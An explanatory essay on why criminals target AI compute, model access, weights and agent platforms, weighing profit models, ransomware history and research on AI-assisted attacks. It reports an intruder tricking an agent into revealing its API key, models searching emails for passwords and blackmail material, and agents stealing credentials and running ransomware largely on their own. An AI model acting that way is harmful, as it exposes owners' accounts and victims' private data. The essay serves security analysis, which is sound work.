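# Why criminals target AI compute, model weights and agent platforms

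## What criminals can take from AI systems and how they make money from it

Crime against AI systems is the theft or misuse, usually for profit, of the machines that run AI, paid access to AI models, the models themselves, or the passwords and keys that AI software holds. Much of it continues kinds of cybercrime that predate the current AI boom, such as extortion over locked or stolen data and cryptojacking, which means mining cryptocurrency on someone else's machines without permission.

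In a case from March 2026, an intruder stole access to AI models from METR, a nonprofit that tests what such models can do. A METR researcher was running AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks by using other software) on a rented server, and a fault in the login code left the server open to the internet for several days. The intruder got an agent to reveal its API key, the string of characters that identifies an account to a model's provider, and ran up about $600,000 worth of model use over three weeks (METR, 2026). The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR lost no money. Nobody has reported what the intruder earned.

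### Four things worth stealing

The METR intruder took access to a model. Criminals can also take compute, model weights and the keys that agent platforms hold.

Compute is processing capacity, which for AI mostly means graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Cloud companies, AI developers, universities and ordinary firms own GPUs, and everyone else rents them by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour. A thief who uses someone's chips slows or stops the owner's work on them until the owner cuts off the thief's access. After that, the thief keeps only what the chips produced, such as mined cryptocurrency. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, the owner loses little beyond the electricity or the rent.

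A developer owns its model and sells access, the right to use it, by subscription or by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. The customer owns the account. Legitimate plans of the kind that criminal resellers undercut cost $100 to $250 a month, according to research described in *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026). LLMjacking, the use or resale of someone else's access at that person's expense, can happen without shutting the customer out. METR's staff were slow to notice anything wrong because they were used to odd error messages during heavy testing. The customer loses money, or the provider does if it forgives the bill, and either way the criminal activity uses the provider's chips.

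Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) spends at least tens of millions of dollars on compute for training, plus the cost of staff and data. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. After a theft, the developer still has the weights and can keep selling access to the model, but it is no longer the only one able to run the model and no longer decides who uses it. Developers of open-weight models give up that control by choice and let anyone download the weights, so nobody needs to steal them.

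Agent platforms are software that builds, runs or connects AI agents. To act for users, they must hold the users' keys to services such as mailboxes, company databases, cloud accounts and model providers. These keys cost almost nothing to issue, so a stolen key is worth only what it gives access to. It keeps working for both the thief and its owner until the owner notices the theft and cancels it. Once METR understood what had happened, it revoked the researcher's access and replaced every credential on the machine.

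### The criminal's profit

Whether any of this is worth stealing for money depends on six quantities:

expected profit = victims reached × chance of success × takings per victim × share kept after cash-out − cost of the attack − expected penalty

Victims reached is the number of people, machines or companies the criminal attacks. The chance of success is the fraction of those attacks that yield something to use, sell or hold to ransom. Takings per victim is the money from one successful attack, whether it comes from a currency exchange, a buyer of stolen keys or the victim. Cash-out means turning what the criminal stole into spendable money, and the share kept is what remains after launderers and partners take their cuts. The cost of the attack includes tools, servers, purchased break-ins and the criminal's own time. The expected penalty is the chance of conviction multiplied by the punishment's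 equivalent in money.

In a hypothetical example, a criminal tries 1,000 servers, gets into 2% of them, takes $200 from each and keeps 70% after cash-out, which makes $2,800. After $500 of costs and an expected penalty of $300, the profit is $2,000. If the criminal keeps only 20%, the same 20 break-ins bring in $800 and there is no profit. The number of attempts, success rate, amount taken and share kept are multiplied together, so a very small value for any one of them can eliminate the profit even when the others are large.

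*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version, where an attack's value is the profit per exploit times the number of victims affected, minus the cost of finding a vulnerability and writing the exploit (the code that takes advantage of it). "Profit per exploit" combines several of the terms above. Keeping them separate is helpful for AI assets, because an asset can be worth a great deal to its owner and still be hard to sell.

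Carlini and colleagues adapt their formula from a game-theoretic model in *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017). Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. In the model, the attacker's profit is the ransom times the expected number of victims who pay, minus a cost for each unit of effort and a fixed cost of developing the software. Each additional unit of effort compromises fewer new victims. If there is only one group of targets, the chance that any one of them is compromised is a/(D + a), where a is the attacker's effort and D is the base difficulty. If D is 10, an effort of 10 compromises half the targets, and an effort of 20 compromises two thirds. Costs rise linearly with effort, so beyond some point more effort reduces profit. If no level of effort would bring in enough to cover the costs, the attacker's best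 choice is not to attack.

The penalty term comes from the economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted in 1974). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects more satisfaction from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Let Y be the income from the offence, p the chance of conviction, f the punishment in money, and U the function that turns money into satisfaction. The expected satisfaction from the offence is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y). For someone indifferent to risk, U is a straight line and the choice depends only on Y − pf, so the expected penalty is pf. Becker converted prison time into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value the prisoner places on his lost freedom.

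Becker cited studies which found that the chance of conviction usually deterred people more than the severity of the sentence did. In his theory, this means that offenders on balance like risk. If they do, pf overstates how much the law deters them. Online, the chance of conviction also looks low for anyone who runs services that other criminals use. Ross Anderson and his co-authors judge the authorities particularly bad at prosecuting such people, in a 2019 abstract reproduced in Schneier (2019), *The Cost of Cybercrime*. To pass Becker's test, though, a theft of AI assets has to earn more than whatever else the same criminal could be doing, not just make a profit. For many of them, the alternative is ordinary ransomware.

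### Division of labour

Few criminals do the whole job themselves. Access brokers break into systems and sell the access. Malware authors sell or rent out malicious software. Resellers find customers for what is stolen, such as cheap use of an AI model. Extortionists demand payment from the victim, often through double extortion, which means charging both to unlock data and to keep a stolen copy from being published. The trade in hijacked AI models already works this way. According to *Cloud service hijacking*, a guide from the security company Red Canary, hijackers typically use credentials that access brokers have harvested and sold, then sell access to the models as a service.

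Renting out attack tools lowers costs mainly by spreading the fixed ones. For *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), Allodi spent about six months building a false identity to get into a Russian criminal market, then studied seven years of its trade. Exploits there cost between $150 and $8,000. Buyers could also rent an exploit kit for a week to a month. These kits are web servers that deliver ready-made attacks to the computers of people redirected to them, and renting one appeared to cut the cost of an attack drastically. A kit's developer pays once to write it and recovers the money from many renters, who don't need the skill to write their own. Allodi also found that criminals were less likely to use expensive exploits on a large scale.

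Specialists also get better at the one thing they do. *Beyond the Hype* (Lyne and MacColl, 2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists specialisation among the causes of ransomware's rise, because it turned criminal skills into standard goods and made each participant more productive. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a 2026 study of how criminals use AI tools, treats cybercrime as an ecosystem of small and medium-sized technology start-ups. According to the University of Strathclyde, where one of its authors works, the study describes most cybercrime as already industrialised and dependent on ready-made tools.

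Criminals who divide the work among specialists must give each one a cut, and a buyer cannot sue a seller who cheats. The market Allodi studied punished swindlers, and most of its sellers used escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer has the goods. Cryptocurrency made it easier to cash out, which Lyne told Computer Weekly used to be a "massive pain in the backside" for cybercriminals.

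### Victims' losses and criminals' gains

Reports of these crimes nearly always give the victim's loss, which for stolen access to AI models may be much larger than the criminal's income. For stolen cash the two are about the same, and Becker described theft as a transfer in which the thief gains what the victim loses. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), as described by Tredger, covers a service that sells unlimited use of AI models for about $60 a month and probably depends on stolen keys. It links the service to someone who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. At $60 each, the service would need about 16,000 monthly customers to take in that much.

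The victim's bill exceeds the reseller's income because the victim is charged list price for every token, while the reseller's customers pay a flat fee and would never buy so many tokens at full price. By one developer's account on Reddit, a key theft raised a three-person Mexican firm's bill for Google's Gemini models from about $180 a month to $82,000 in two days. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports the increase as roughly 455-fold, but a thief who resold that access probably made far less than $82,000. Extortion victims can also lose more than the attacker gains. In the model by Laszka and colleagues, a victim loses money from interrupted business whether or not it pays the ransom, and none of that money reaches the attacker.

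Loss totals for whole countries are even less reliable. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, a 2011 Microsoft Research paper by Florêncio and Herley, shows how a single answer can distort them. Suppose one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000 and nobody else reports a loss. The average loss is $50, which becomes $10 billion across 200 million adults. Wrong answers don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but anyone can exaggerate without limit. In a 2006 American survey of identity theft with about 5,000 respondents, the analysts excluded two answers as mistaken. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, tripling it.

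*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson et al., 2012) set up a framework for the separate kinds of cost instead of giving a single total. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson et al., 2019) repeated the exercise, with much the same results. In a talk, co-author Clayton (2020) gave headline figures of about 10 cents a person for cybercrime in the narrow sense and roughly $100 a person for defence. Both studies are older than the trade in stolen AI access, but they show how far a crime's cost to society can exceed anything the criminals could have earned.

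Many of the figures for AI crime come from companies that sell protection against it. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put the potential cost to a victim at more than $100,000 a day, which is not an average of real bills. In Tredger's article, an engineer at the security company ESET calls large South African telecoms firms and banks primary targets but says there is little data for the country. The vendors' commercial interest doesn't make them wrong. The bill of nearly $1 million in Google's research is far above Sysdig's daily figure, although Google sells security services too. Bills are good evidence of what victims lost, but resellers' posted prices are better evidence of what criminals can charge. Estimating profit also requires the number of customers, which outsiders seldom know.

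### The question in dispute

In May 2026 METR came under attack again. It had received a tip that the hackers appeared to be after money and might want access to frontier models. Such access is much more limited than having the weights, and it is disputed whether criminals will go after either the weights or training clusters, the large groups of linked GPUs on which developers train frontier models.

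Lyne and MacColl's account of ransomware suggests that criminals change their methods when the old ones stop making money, so for now they will keep to mining, reselling access and extortion. If Carlini and colleagues are right, criminals will attack a wider range of targets, because AI is making skilled criminal labour cheap enough to use against systems that were not worth the effort before. A third view is that thieves will go after frontier weights because some governments and companies want them, can afford the hardware to run them, and would pay a criminal for a copy.

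## The view that criminals will keep to what already pays

Most people who make money from cybercrime use methods that other criminals have already shown to work. Lyne and MacColl compare them to "badly run tech startups as opposed to research labs" and think they will keep copying. So many organisations have weak defences that the supply of victims is practically unlimited, and a gang whose phishing emails still get it into companies gains little by designing something better. A new method takes time and may fail. Criminals therefore innovate when doing so raises profits, or when better defences have cut what the old methods earn.

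If criminals keep to what already pays, a valuable new target does not attract them by itself. Mining cryptocurrency on hijacked GPUs is ordinary cryptojacking on better chips, and reselling stolen access to AI models is much like reselling any other stolen account. Stealing a frontier developer's weights would require a harder break-in than usual and a kind of buyer few criminals have dealt with.

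### How ransomware became a business

Early attempts at computer extortion earned little. When ransomware took off in the late 2010s, it used many of the techniques of banking malware, which was nearly a decade old. Lyne and MacColl put the growth down to changes in how criminals did business, including the specialisation and use of cryptocurrency described above. Gangs switched from targeting individuals to targeting organisations, which could pay more. They began running attacks by hand, choosing what to steal and how much to demand from each victim. Some organised themselves like companies and built brands, which made them notorious and gave victims some reason to believe their promises.

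*Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025), by Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, describes how the economics of ransomware changed. A decade ago break-ins were cheap, and the same people wrote the ransomware, carried out the attack and negotiated the payment. As companies improved their backups, fewer needed to pay to get their data back. Gangs responded with double extortion, in which they also threaten to leak stolen data, and recruited affiliates, partners who attack with the gang's software and keep most of the ransom. As they grew, gangs began paying outsiders for break-ins, data storage and harassing phone calls. Affiliates demanded larger cuts, and in 2024 two leading ransomware brands collapsed.

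The adoption of data theft fits Lyne and MacColl's account well, because gangs turned to it after backups had weakened their old threat. The move from individuals to organisations fits less well, since it looks like a search for higher profits and not a response to falling ones. Their rule allows for both, because under it criminals innovate whenever doing so pays. But the rule therefore can't exclude the theft of weights without evidence that stealing them would cost more than it earned.

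### Cl0p's surplus of victims

In May 2023 a ransomware gang called Cl0p began exploiting a flaw in MOVEit, a program that companies use to transfer files, and took data relating to more than a thousand organisations. Extortionists normally contact their victims, but Cl0p posted a notice telling hundreds of businesses to get in touch by 14 June or be named on its website. The CyberWire's *Cl0p may have been too successful with its most recent caper* reports a guess from people in the security industry that the gang had taken too much data to work out whose it was.

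Nobody outside Cl0p knows whether that guess is right. If it is, more victims would not have earned the gang more money, because it could not deal with the ones it had. Lyne and MacColl use the case to argue that AI tools for finding software flaws will not change ransomware much, since gangs already have all the access they can use. The falling price of access also supports their argument. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from the security firm Darkweb IQ reported by The Record.

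Cl0p has run five campaigns of this kind, each time exploiting a flaw in one widely used product to steal data from many of that product's customers. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many victims paid. The last column is the product of its figures.

| Product and year | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Number that paid |
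|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | over 100 | close to 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | close to 20% | 20 to 30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | about 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none that Coveware recorded | none known |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | no estimate | very low | unknown |

Few MOVEit victims paid, but they probably outnumbered those who paid in either earlier campaign. Coveware thought at the time that Cl0p could earn as much as $100 million, according to SecurityWeek's *MOVEit Hack Could Earn Cybercriminals $100M as Number of Confirmed Victims Grows*. That would be $1.3 million to $2 million from each paying victim, and other experts doubted that the campaign had been that successful.

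Cl0p's next campaign fits poorly with Lyne and MacColl's view that criminals innovate when returns fall. Returns had fallen sharply by 2024, yet Cl0p ran the same scheme again on Oracle's customers. Coveware's explanation is that extortion based only on stolen data is cheap enough to repeat even when few victims pay.

### Why repetition beats a single rich target

Suppose a criminal runs a script that checks 100,000 hosts (computers connected to the internet) for AI servers that their owners have left unprotected. The scan costs $1,000, finds 1% of the hosts open and earns $50 from each. Now suppose another criminal spends $150,000 trying to break into one AI developer, with a 5% chance of stealing weights that would sell for $2 million. Leaving out cash-out and the expected penalty, and using invented numbers throughout, the two plans compare as follows:

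- scan: 100,000 × 0.01 × $50 − $1,000 = $49,000 profit
- targeted break-in: 0.05 × $2,000,000 − $150,000 = $50,000 loss

The scan would still break even if only 20 of the 100,000 hosts were open. To break even, the break-in would need a 7.5% chance of success, a buyer paying $3 million, or a cost of no more than $100,000. Even at a 7.5% chance, a criminal who tried once would usually lose the whole $150,000.

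An expensive attack can still be profitable. The exploit Cl0p used against Accellion reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, more than the targeted break-in in the example cost, but it gave Cl0p access to more than a hundred companies, and Coveware thinks the campaign earned tens of millions.

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2014) calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost, or C(2N) ≪ 2C(N), where C is the cost and N the number attacked. Attacks that need work on each victim, such as a researched phone call, are non-scalable, and their cost rises in proportion to N. Most types of attack are non-scalable, but ordinary internet users mainly face scalable ones. Herley told a 2010 conference, covered in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, that when income rises in step with the number of victims and costs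 don't, "you attack everyone as often as possible".

Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives an example of an attack that fails this test. Some people use their dog's name as a bank password, so a thief who learned the name could occasionally empty an account. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield, so trying the attack on the whole population leads to "bankruptcy in expectation".

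An attacker who works on each victim individually has to pick victims of well above average value. Herley argued in a 2010 conference paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, that this requires value to be both visible from outside and concentrated in a few people. His later paper calculates how informative the visible signs must be. Let d be the fraction of targets that are profitable to attack and T the fraction of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to profit. The attacker needs a sign that is at least T/d times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 must succeed, the sign has to be 500 times as common. For comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14 times as common among women who have breast cancer as among women who don't.

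This part of Herley's argument doesn't apply to model weights, because it is public knowledge which companies develop frontier models, and thieves don't have to search for them. His argument about cash-out applies better. He points out that banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so password thieves need "money mules", people who receive a transfer and send it on in a form that the bank can't reverse. Each mule is good for one or two uses, so thieves are limited by how many they can recruit. Other kinds of stolen access also earned little. For example, a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently made its owners $2.7 million.

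Those figures are old, and Herley underrated ransomware. He gave it a single sentence, saying it worked best on people without good backups. Extortion became very profitable once victims could pay in cryptocurrency, which supports his general point that getting paid is the hard part.

### Attackers who put off new work

A criminal with a working exploit also has a reason not to write another. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, treat this as a problem of timing. Of N computers, a fraction θ is open to the attacker's current exploit. Owners install fixes at a rate λ, so after time t the number still open is Nθe^(−λt). A new exploit costs C to develop and earns r from each machine. Δθ is the additional fraction of machines that it would reach, and δ is how heavily the attacker discounts future income. The best time to bring in the new exploit is then

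T* = (1/δ) · ln[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) · Δθ · N ]

The attacker waits longer to introduce a new exploit if it is expensive, and less time if it gives access to many more machines. A second exploit for the same version of the same program adds almost no machines, so Δθ is about zero and the attacker has little reason to write it.

Allodi and colleagues tested this on records from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers and up to three years of attacks. They paired attacks with later ones, which gave about 2.3 million observations. Attackers generally used one exploit per software version. The exception was Internet Explorer 7, where the second exploit was nearly a copy of the first and so took almost no work to make. When two attacks came 1,000 days apart, the later one still used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi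 and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, found that an exploit lasted about two years before another replaced it.

The evidence is limited because the researchers collected the data in 2013 and their regressions explain only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. They accept that a shortage of skilled exploit writers could produce a similar pattern, and they left out specialised groups that go after a few valuable targets. The results are a good reason to expect thieves to keep using old methods against exposed AI servers, but they have little direct bearing on someone who has already decided to steal from a frontier developer.

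### Gangs that choose rich victims

Some extortionists use methods that Herley's reasoning suggests would be unprofitable. In big-game hunting, a ransomware gang picks large, rich organisations and studies them before it attacks. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a gang, Silent Ransom, that phones staff at law firms while posing as IT support and has sent people into offices to get at the computers. In the second quarter of 2026, Coveware's clients who paid a ransom paid $1.88 million on average, against a median of $150,000, and large payments to Silent Ransom were a main cause of the gap. By October, several gangs were reading senior partners' web profiles to tailor calls to them. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) forecasts that the campaign will reach most of the Am Law 100, a ranking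 of the largest American law firms.

Law firms meet Herley's two conditions. Their value is visible, because a firm's website lists its partners, their phone numbers and the kind of work they do, and it is concentrated in a limited number of firms with sensitive client files. The gang can also reuse its callers and script at the next firm. Most important, the victim is also the buyer, so the gang knows who might pay before it calls.

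Most extortion still hits smaller organisations. In the same quarter, those with 11 to 10,000 employees made up 75.8% of Coveware's cases and larger ones 19.2%. Akira, a gang that takes victims of any size, accounted for 34% of cases in the third quarter of 2025. It made lower demands and got paid more often than average, while gangs that held out for rich victims spent more and got paid less often. Many gangs also break into whatever networks they can with little effort, then work on the victims who look worth it. Herley noted the same sequence in the Nigerian advance-fee scam, which starts with mass email and becomes laborious only once somebody replies.

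The objection still has force. Coveware itself expects shrinking profits to push gangs towards "white whale" organisations, and reports that a member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15% of a ransom in return for access. So Lyne and MacColl's view can't rest on criminals disliking expensive work, because some will do it when they can see who will pay. On that reading, doubt about who would buy model weights protects them from these criminals more than the difficulty of the break-in does.

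### What to expect for AI

If Lyne and MacColl are right, criminals will keep to mining, reselling access and extortion, and will use AI mainly to save labour on work they already do. Leaked chats from the Black Basta gang show members discussing ChatGPT for phishing, debugging and checking stolen email addresses. Even in the JADEPUFFER ransomware attacks, which an AI agent carried out, a person chose the targets. Lyne and MacColl think AI could help more with sorting through stolen data, because gangs often steal whole databases but lack the time or the English to read them. One group, FulcrumSec, has already used a language model to find material for pressuring a victim.

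Criminals' choice of models also fits this view. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a 2026 review by the security company ReliaQuest, found that most criminals were trying to misuse existing models because building their own cost too much. Many preferred open-weight models with the safety restrictions removed, which are weaker than frontier models but more predictable and can run on the user's own machine. Those who wanted a frontier model looked for a cheap or specially approved account. Neither group needs to steal weights for its own use, which leaves resale or ransom as the motive for stealing them.

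The clearest evidence against the view would be criminals selling stolen frontier weights for a profit. A gang that spent months inside an AI developer's network and passed up customer data and keys to get at the weights would be almost as strong evidence. Lyne and MacColl also say that ransomware gangs are unlikely to adopt AI agents widely unless existing methods become much less profitable, so wide adoption while those methods still paid well would count against their view.

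Returns from ransomware are already falling. *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (Infosecurity Magazine) reports that payments to gangs fell 8% in 2025 while attacks rose 50%, so the average attack brought in about 39% less. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the share of clients of the security firm GuidePoint who paid fell from 50% to under 21% in a year, though the later figure comes from only 29 cases. So far gangs have mostly responded with more ransomware attacks. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims and more active groups in the third quarter of 2026.

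If the decline continues, gangs will have a motive to look for something new, by Lyne and MacColl's own reasoning. Coveware expects some to find other ways of making money from the networks they break into. How widely they search depends on what a new attack costs. In the model by Allodi and colleagues, an attacker for whom a new exploit costs almost nothing has no reason to wait, and may use it even if it gives access to few additional machines.

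## The view that cheap AI labour will widen the range of targets

Carlini and colleagues think language models will make new kinds of attack cheap enough to be profitable. Today skilled work is too expensive to use on each of many victims, or on programs with few users. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times less. Criminals therefore leave little-used software alone, even though hardly anyone has checked it for flaws.

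The cost of labour also explains why so many criminals use ransomware. A gang with thousands of infected computers can't read what is on each of them, so it locks the files, which works on nearly all of them. Many victims have something they would pay more to protect, such as private messages, but someone would have to find it. A language model can do the reading, and if it makes things up in 10% of cases, the criminal loses only about 10% of the income.

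Carlini and colleagues considered criminals about as capable as today's ransomware gangs. They did not expect the models of early 2025 to give much help to sophisticated attackers who steal millions from a single victim. A developer of frontier models is that sort of victim, so their argument applies to frontier weights only if models have improved a great deal since then.

### What the researchers tested

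Several of the tests used half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, a bankrupt American energy company. The emails have been public since 2002. A dash means no cost is given for the test.

| Task | Model | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find passwords in the Enron emails | Cheap models such as GPT-4o mini | Over 600 found, over 95% of them real; a standard tool found just over 300, just under 70% real | $60 to $100; standard tool $1.50 |
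| Find blackmail material in the same emails | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One extramarital affair | Several thousand dollars |
| Find personal details in 540 of a researcher's photos | Llama 3.2 Vision, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Relatives' names, birth dates, addresses and medical information | – |
| Find financial documents in 1 million web images | Qwen-VL-72B | 210 flagged, 12 of them sensitive | About $10,000 |
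| Find incriminating talk in 680 Enron recordings | An experimental Gemini model | Three clear cases | Up to $15 |
| Find social security numbers in 83,741 scanned pages about the Kennedy assassination | A multimodal model | 708 real numbers; standard tools found 142 | – |
| Find flaws in 200 Chrome extensions with under 1,000 users each | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 reported, 19 real, 3 of them serious | $270 |
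| Read messages, view pictures and send a message from a Facebook test account | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Did all three, by each of three methods | – |
| Send $500 from a bank's website | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Completed 11 clicks and 7 text entries | $3 |
| Capture passwords on five types of web server | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worked on all five, though it failed to restart one | – |

The researchers also had a model build fake login pages for devices on a local network, as a proof of concept.

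In the password test, the language model cost at least 40 times as much as the standard tool. The extra passwords it found would cover the added cost if each sold for more than about 40 cents. The model's advantage was much larger in other languages. When the researchers translated 1,000 documents into ten languages, the standard tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, less than a tenth of its English total, while the model's count changed by no more than 6% in any language.

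For the blackmail test, the researchers gave Claude each employee's emails together and asked it to describe everyone the employee wrote to. One man discussed groceries with a woman whom Claude took to be his wife, and arranged secret meetings with a colleague. No single email proved the affair, so a program that checks messages one at a time would have missed it. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the expensive model, could find it reliably.

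The browser test cost $90 for each serious flaw. But researchers had to check all 54 reports by hand, and the model could not build working exploits. Companies with millions of users pay $501 on average for a flaw of this type, so one in an extension with a few hundred users would probably be worth much less. Carlini and colleagues accepted that several of their attacks lost money at 2025 prices. They expected that to change, because GPT-4o mini found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price.

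All of these models are now several generations old. In 2025 the researchers judged that models were not yet good at finding zero-days, flaws unknown to a program's maker, in popular software. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), criminals have since planned a mass attack with a zero-day exploit that they had very probably built with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular server-management tool, though the attacker first needed a valid password. One clue to AI's involvement was a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Google helped the tool's maker fix the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

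That case shows that AI can do more of the skilled work than it could in 2025. It doesn't show criminals turning to neglected software, because these criminals chose a popular program and meant to attack everyone who used it.

### What cheaper labour changes in the formula

Suppose AI agents do most of the work in the targeted break-in from the earlier example and cut its cost from $150,000 to $15,000. The chance of success is still 5%, and the weights still sell for $2 million:

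0.05 × $2,000,000 − $15,000 = $85,000 profit

The tenfold saving on labour turns the break-in from a $50,000 loss into a better plan than the scan, which made $49,000. It would add only $900 to the scan's profit, because the scan used hardly any labour to begin with. The break-in would now break even if either its chance of success fell to 0.75% or the buyer paid only $300,000. A criminal with $150,000 could try ten times instead of once, which would give a 40% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. They probably wouldn't be independent, since there are few frontier developers and a company that has caught one intruder will watch for others.

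AI's most direct effect is to lower the cost of an attack. Criminals should also reach more victims, because small or unusual targets become worth attacking. They may take more from each victim if a model finds what that victim most wants to keep private. Their chance of success could rise or fall, since defenders also use AI.

AI helps much less with cashing out. In the bank test, Claude could operate the website for $3, but the attack would not have worked on the bank's real customers, who have to confirm a payment to a new recipient by a second method. A gang could still increase its share of the proceeds by using agents instead of affiliates, but it would still need someone to launder the money.

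Cheaper labour also does not create buyers for stolen weights. If the thief in the example has only a one in ten chance of finding a buyer, the expected income falls to $10,000, which is $5,000 less than the $15,000 cost of the break-in. The risk of arrest stays about the same, because police can still trace the money and the people who handle it.

### Attacks by AI agents in 2026

Google's analysts described an attack in September 2026 in which a thief broke into an organisation's cloud account and built a system of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents scanned other systems for weaknesses and collected passwords and keys, fixing their own errors and changing internet addresses without help. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the campaign took under six hours and compromised thousands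 of credentials. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers considered the agents' speed and independence new, but not their techniques.

The thief's identity is unclear. SiliconANGLE describes a suspected financially motivated actor, while SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group known for planting malicious code in software that developers download. Google counted credentials but did not measure income.

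In the same report, Google's analysts said they had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. CyberInsider reports a narrower claim, that the analysts had seen no system that both discovered and exploited zero-days without human involvement.

By November, Google had seen Russian-speaking hackers carry out what its analysts believe was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish, Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The hackers used a system that the analysts named exploit_agent. It watches for security fixes to widely used software, works out the flaw from each fix, then writes an exploit and uses it on sites that have not yet installed the fix. The hackers' server held data stolen from French media, entertainment and education websites. Because exploit_agent starts from published fixes,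 the flaws it uses are not zero-days, so the narrower September statement may still hold.

The November case supports Carlini and colleagues on cost, since nobody was paid to write each exploit, but it fits their prediction about targets less well. exploit_agent attacks popular software because one exploit then works on many sites, which is how criminals chose targets before AI. One of its scripts deleted back doors that rival attackers had left on the same servers. Other criminals had evidently already found these victims, so access to them is unlikely to fetch a high price.

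The tools also sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces, according to Google's analysts. Someone attacking thousands of websites can tolerate that, but someone who needs time inside an AI developer's network to find and copy its weights probably can't.

Attacks in general have become more frequent. Google counted 22 zero-days in use in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count doesn't separate flaws that AI found from the rest. Much AI-written exploit code fails. After the makers of PHP, a language that many websites run on, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work.

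### How much of JADEPUFFER a person directed

The JADEPUFFER ransomware attacks are the main case the two views disagree about. In July 2026 Sysdig described the first attack as "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end" by a language model, as quoted in Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER*. The agent got in through an exposed copy of Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, then moved to the victim's main database server and carried out the extortion there. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* reports that it retried failed steps by itself. The magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* describes a later attack with a file locker aimed at AI models. When a download failed, the agent found another way in less than five and a half minutes, using six scripts.

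In their RUSI commentary, Lyne and MacColl reject the description "end-to-end", saying that a person was still choosing targets, building the infrastructure and overseeing the attacks at every stage. The security company NCC Group's view is closer to Sysdig's. In Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026), its researchers say the model directed the attack from the initial break-in, without a person controlling every step.

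Part of the disagreement is about where an attack begins. Sysdig's claim covers what happened once the agent had a way in, so a person could still have chosen the target and rented the servers beforehand. The disagreement about human oversight is harder to reconcile, because a security company can see from the victim's side how quickly one command follows another, but not whether someone was monitoring the agent and ready to intervene.

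The economics depend on how many attacks one person can run. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a 2025 case in which the company's own model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If every task took a person the same time, one operator could run five to ten times as many attacks as before. The operator's work would still grow with the number of victims, so the attack would not be scalable in Herley's sense. It would become scalable if the operator could supply a list of targets and do nothing more. On Lyne and MacColl's account, JADEPUFFER's operator had not reached that point.

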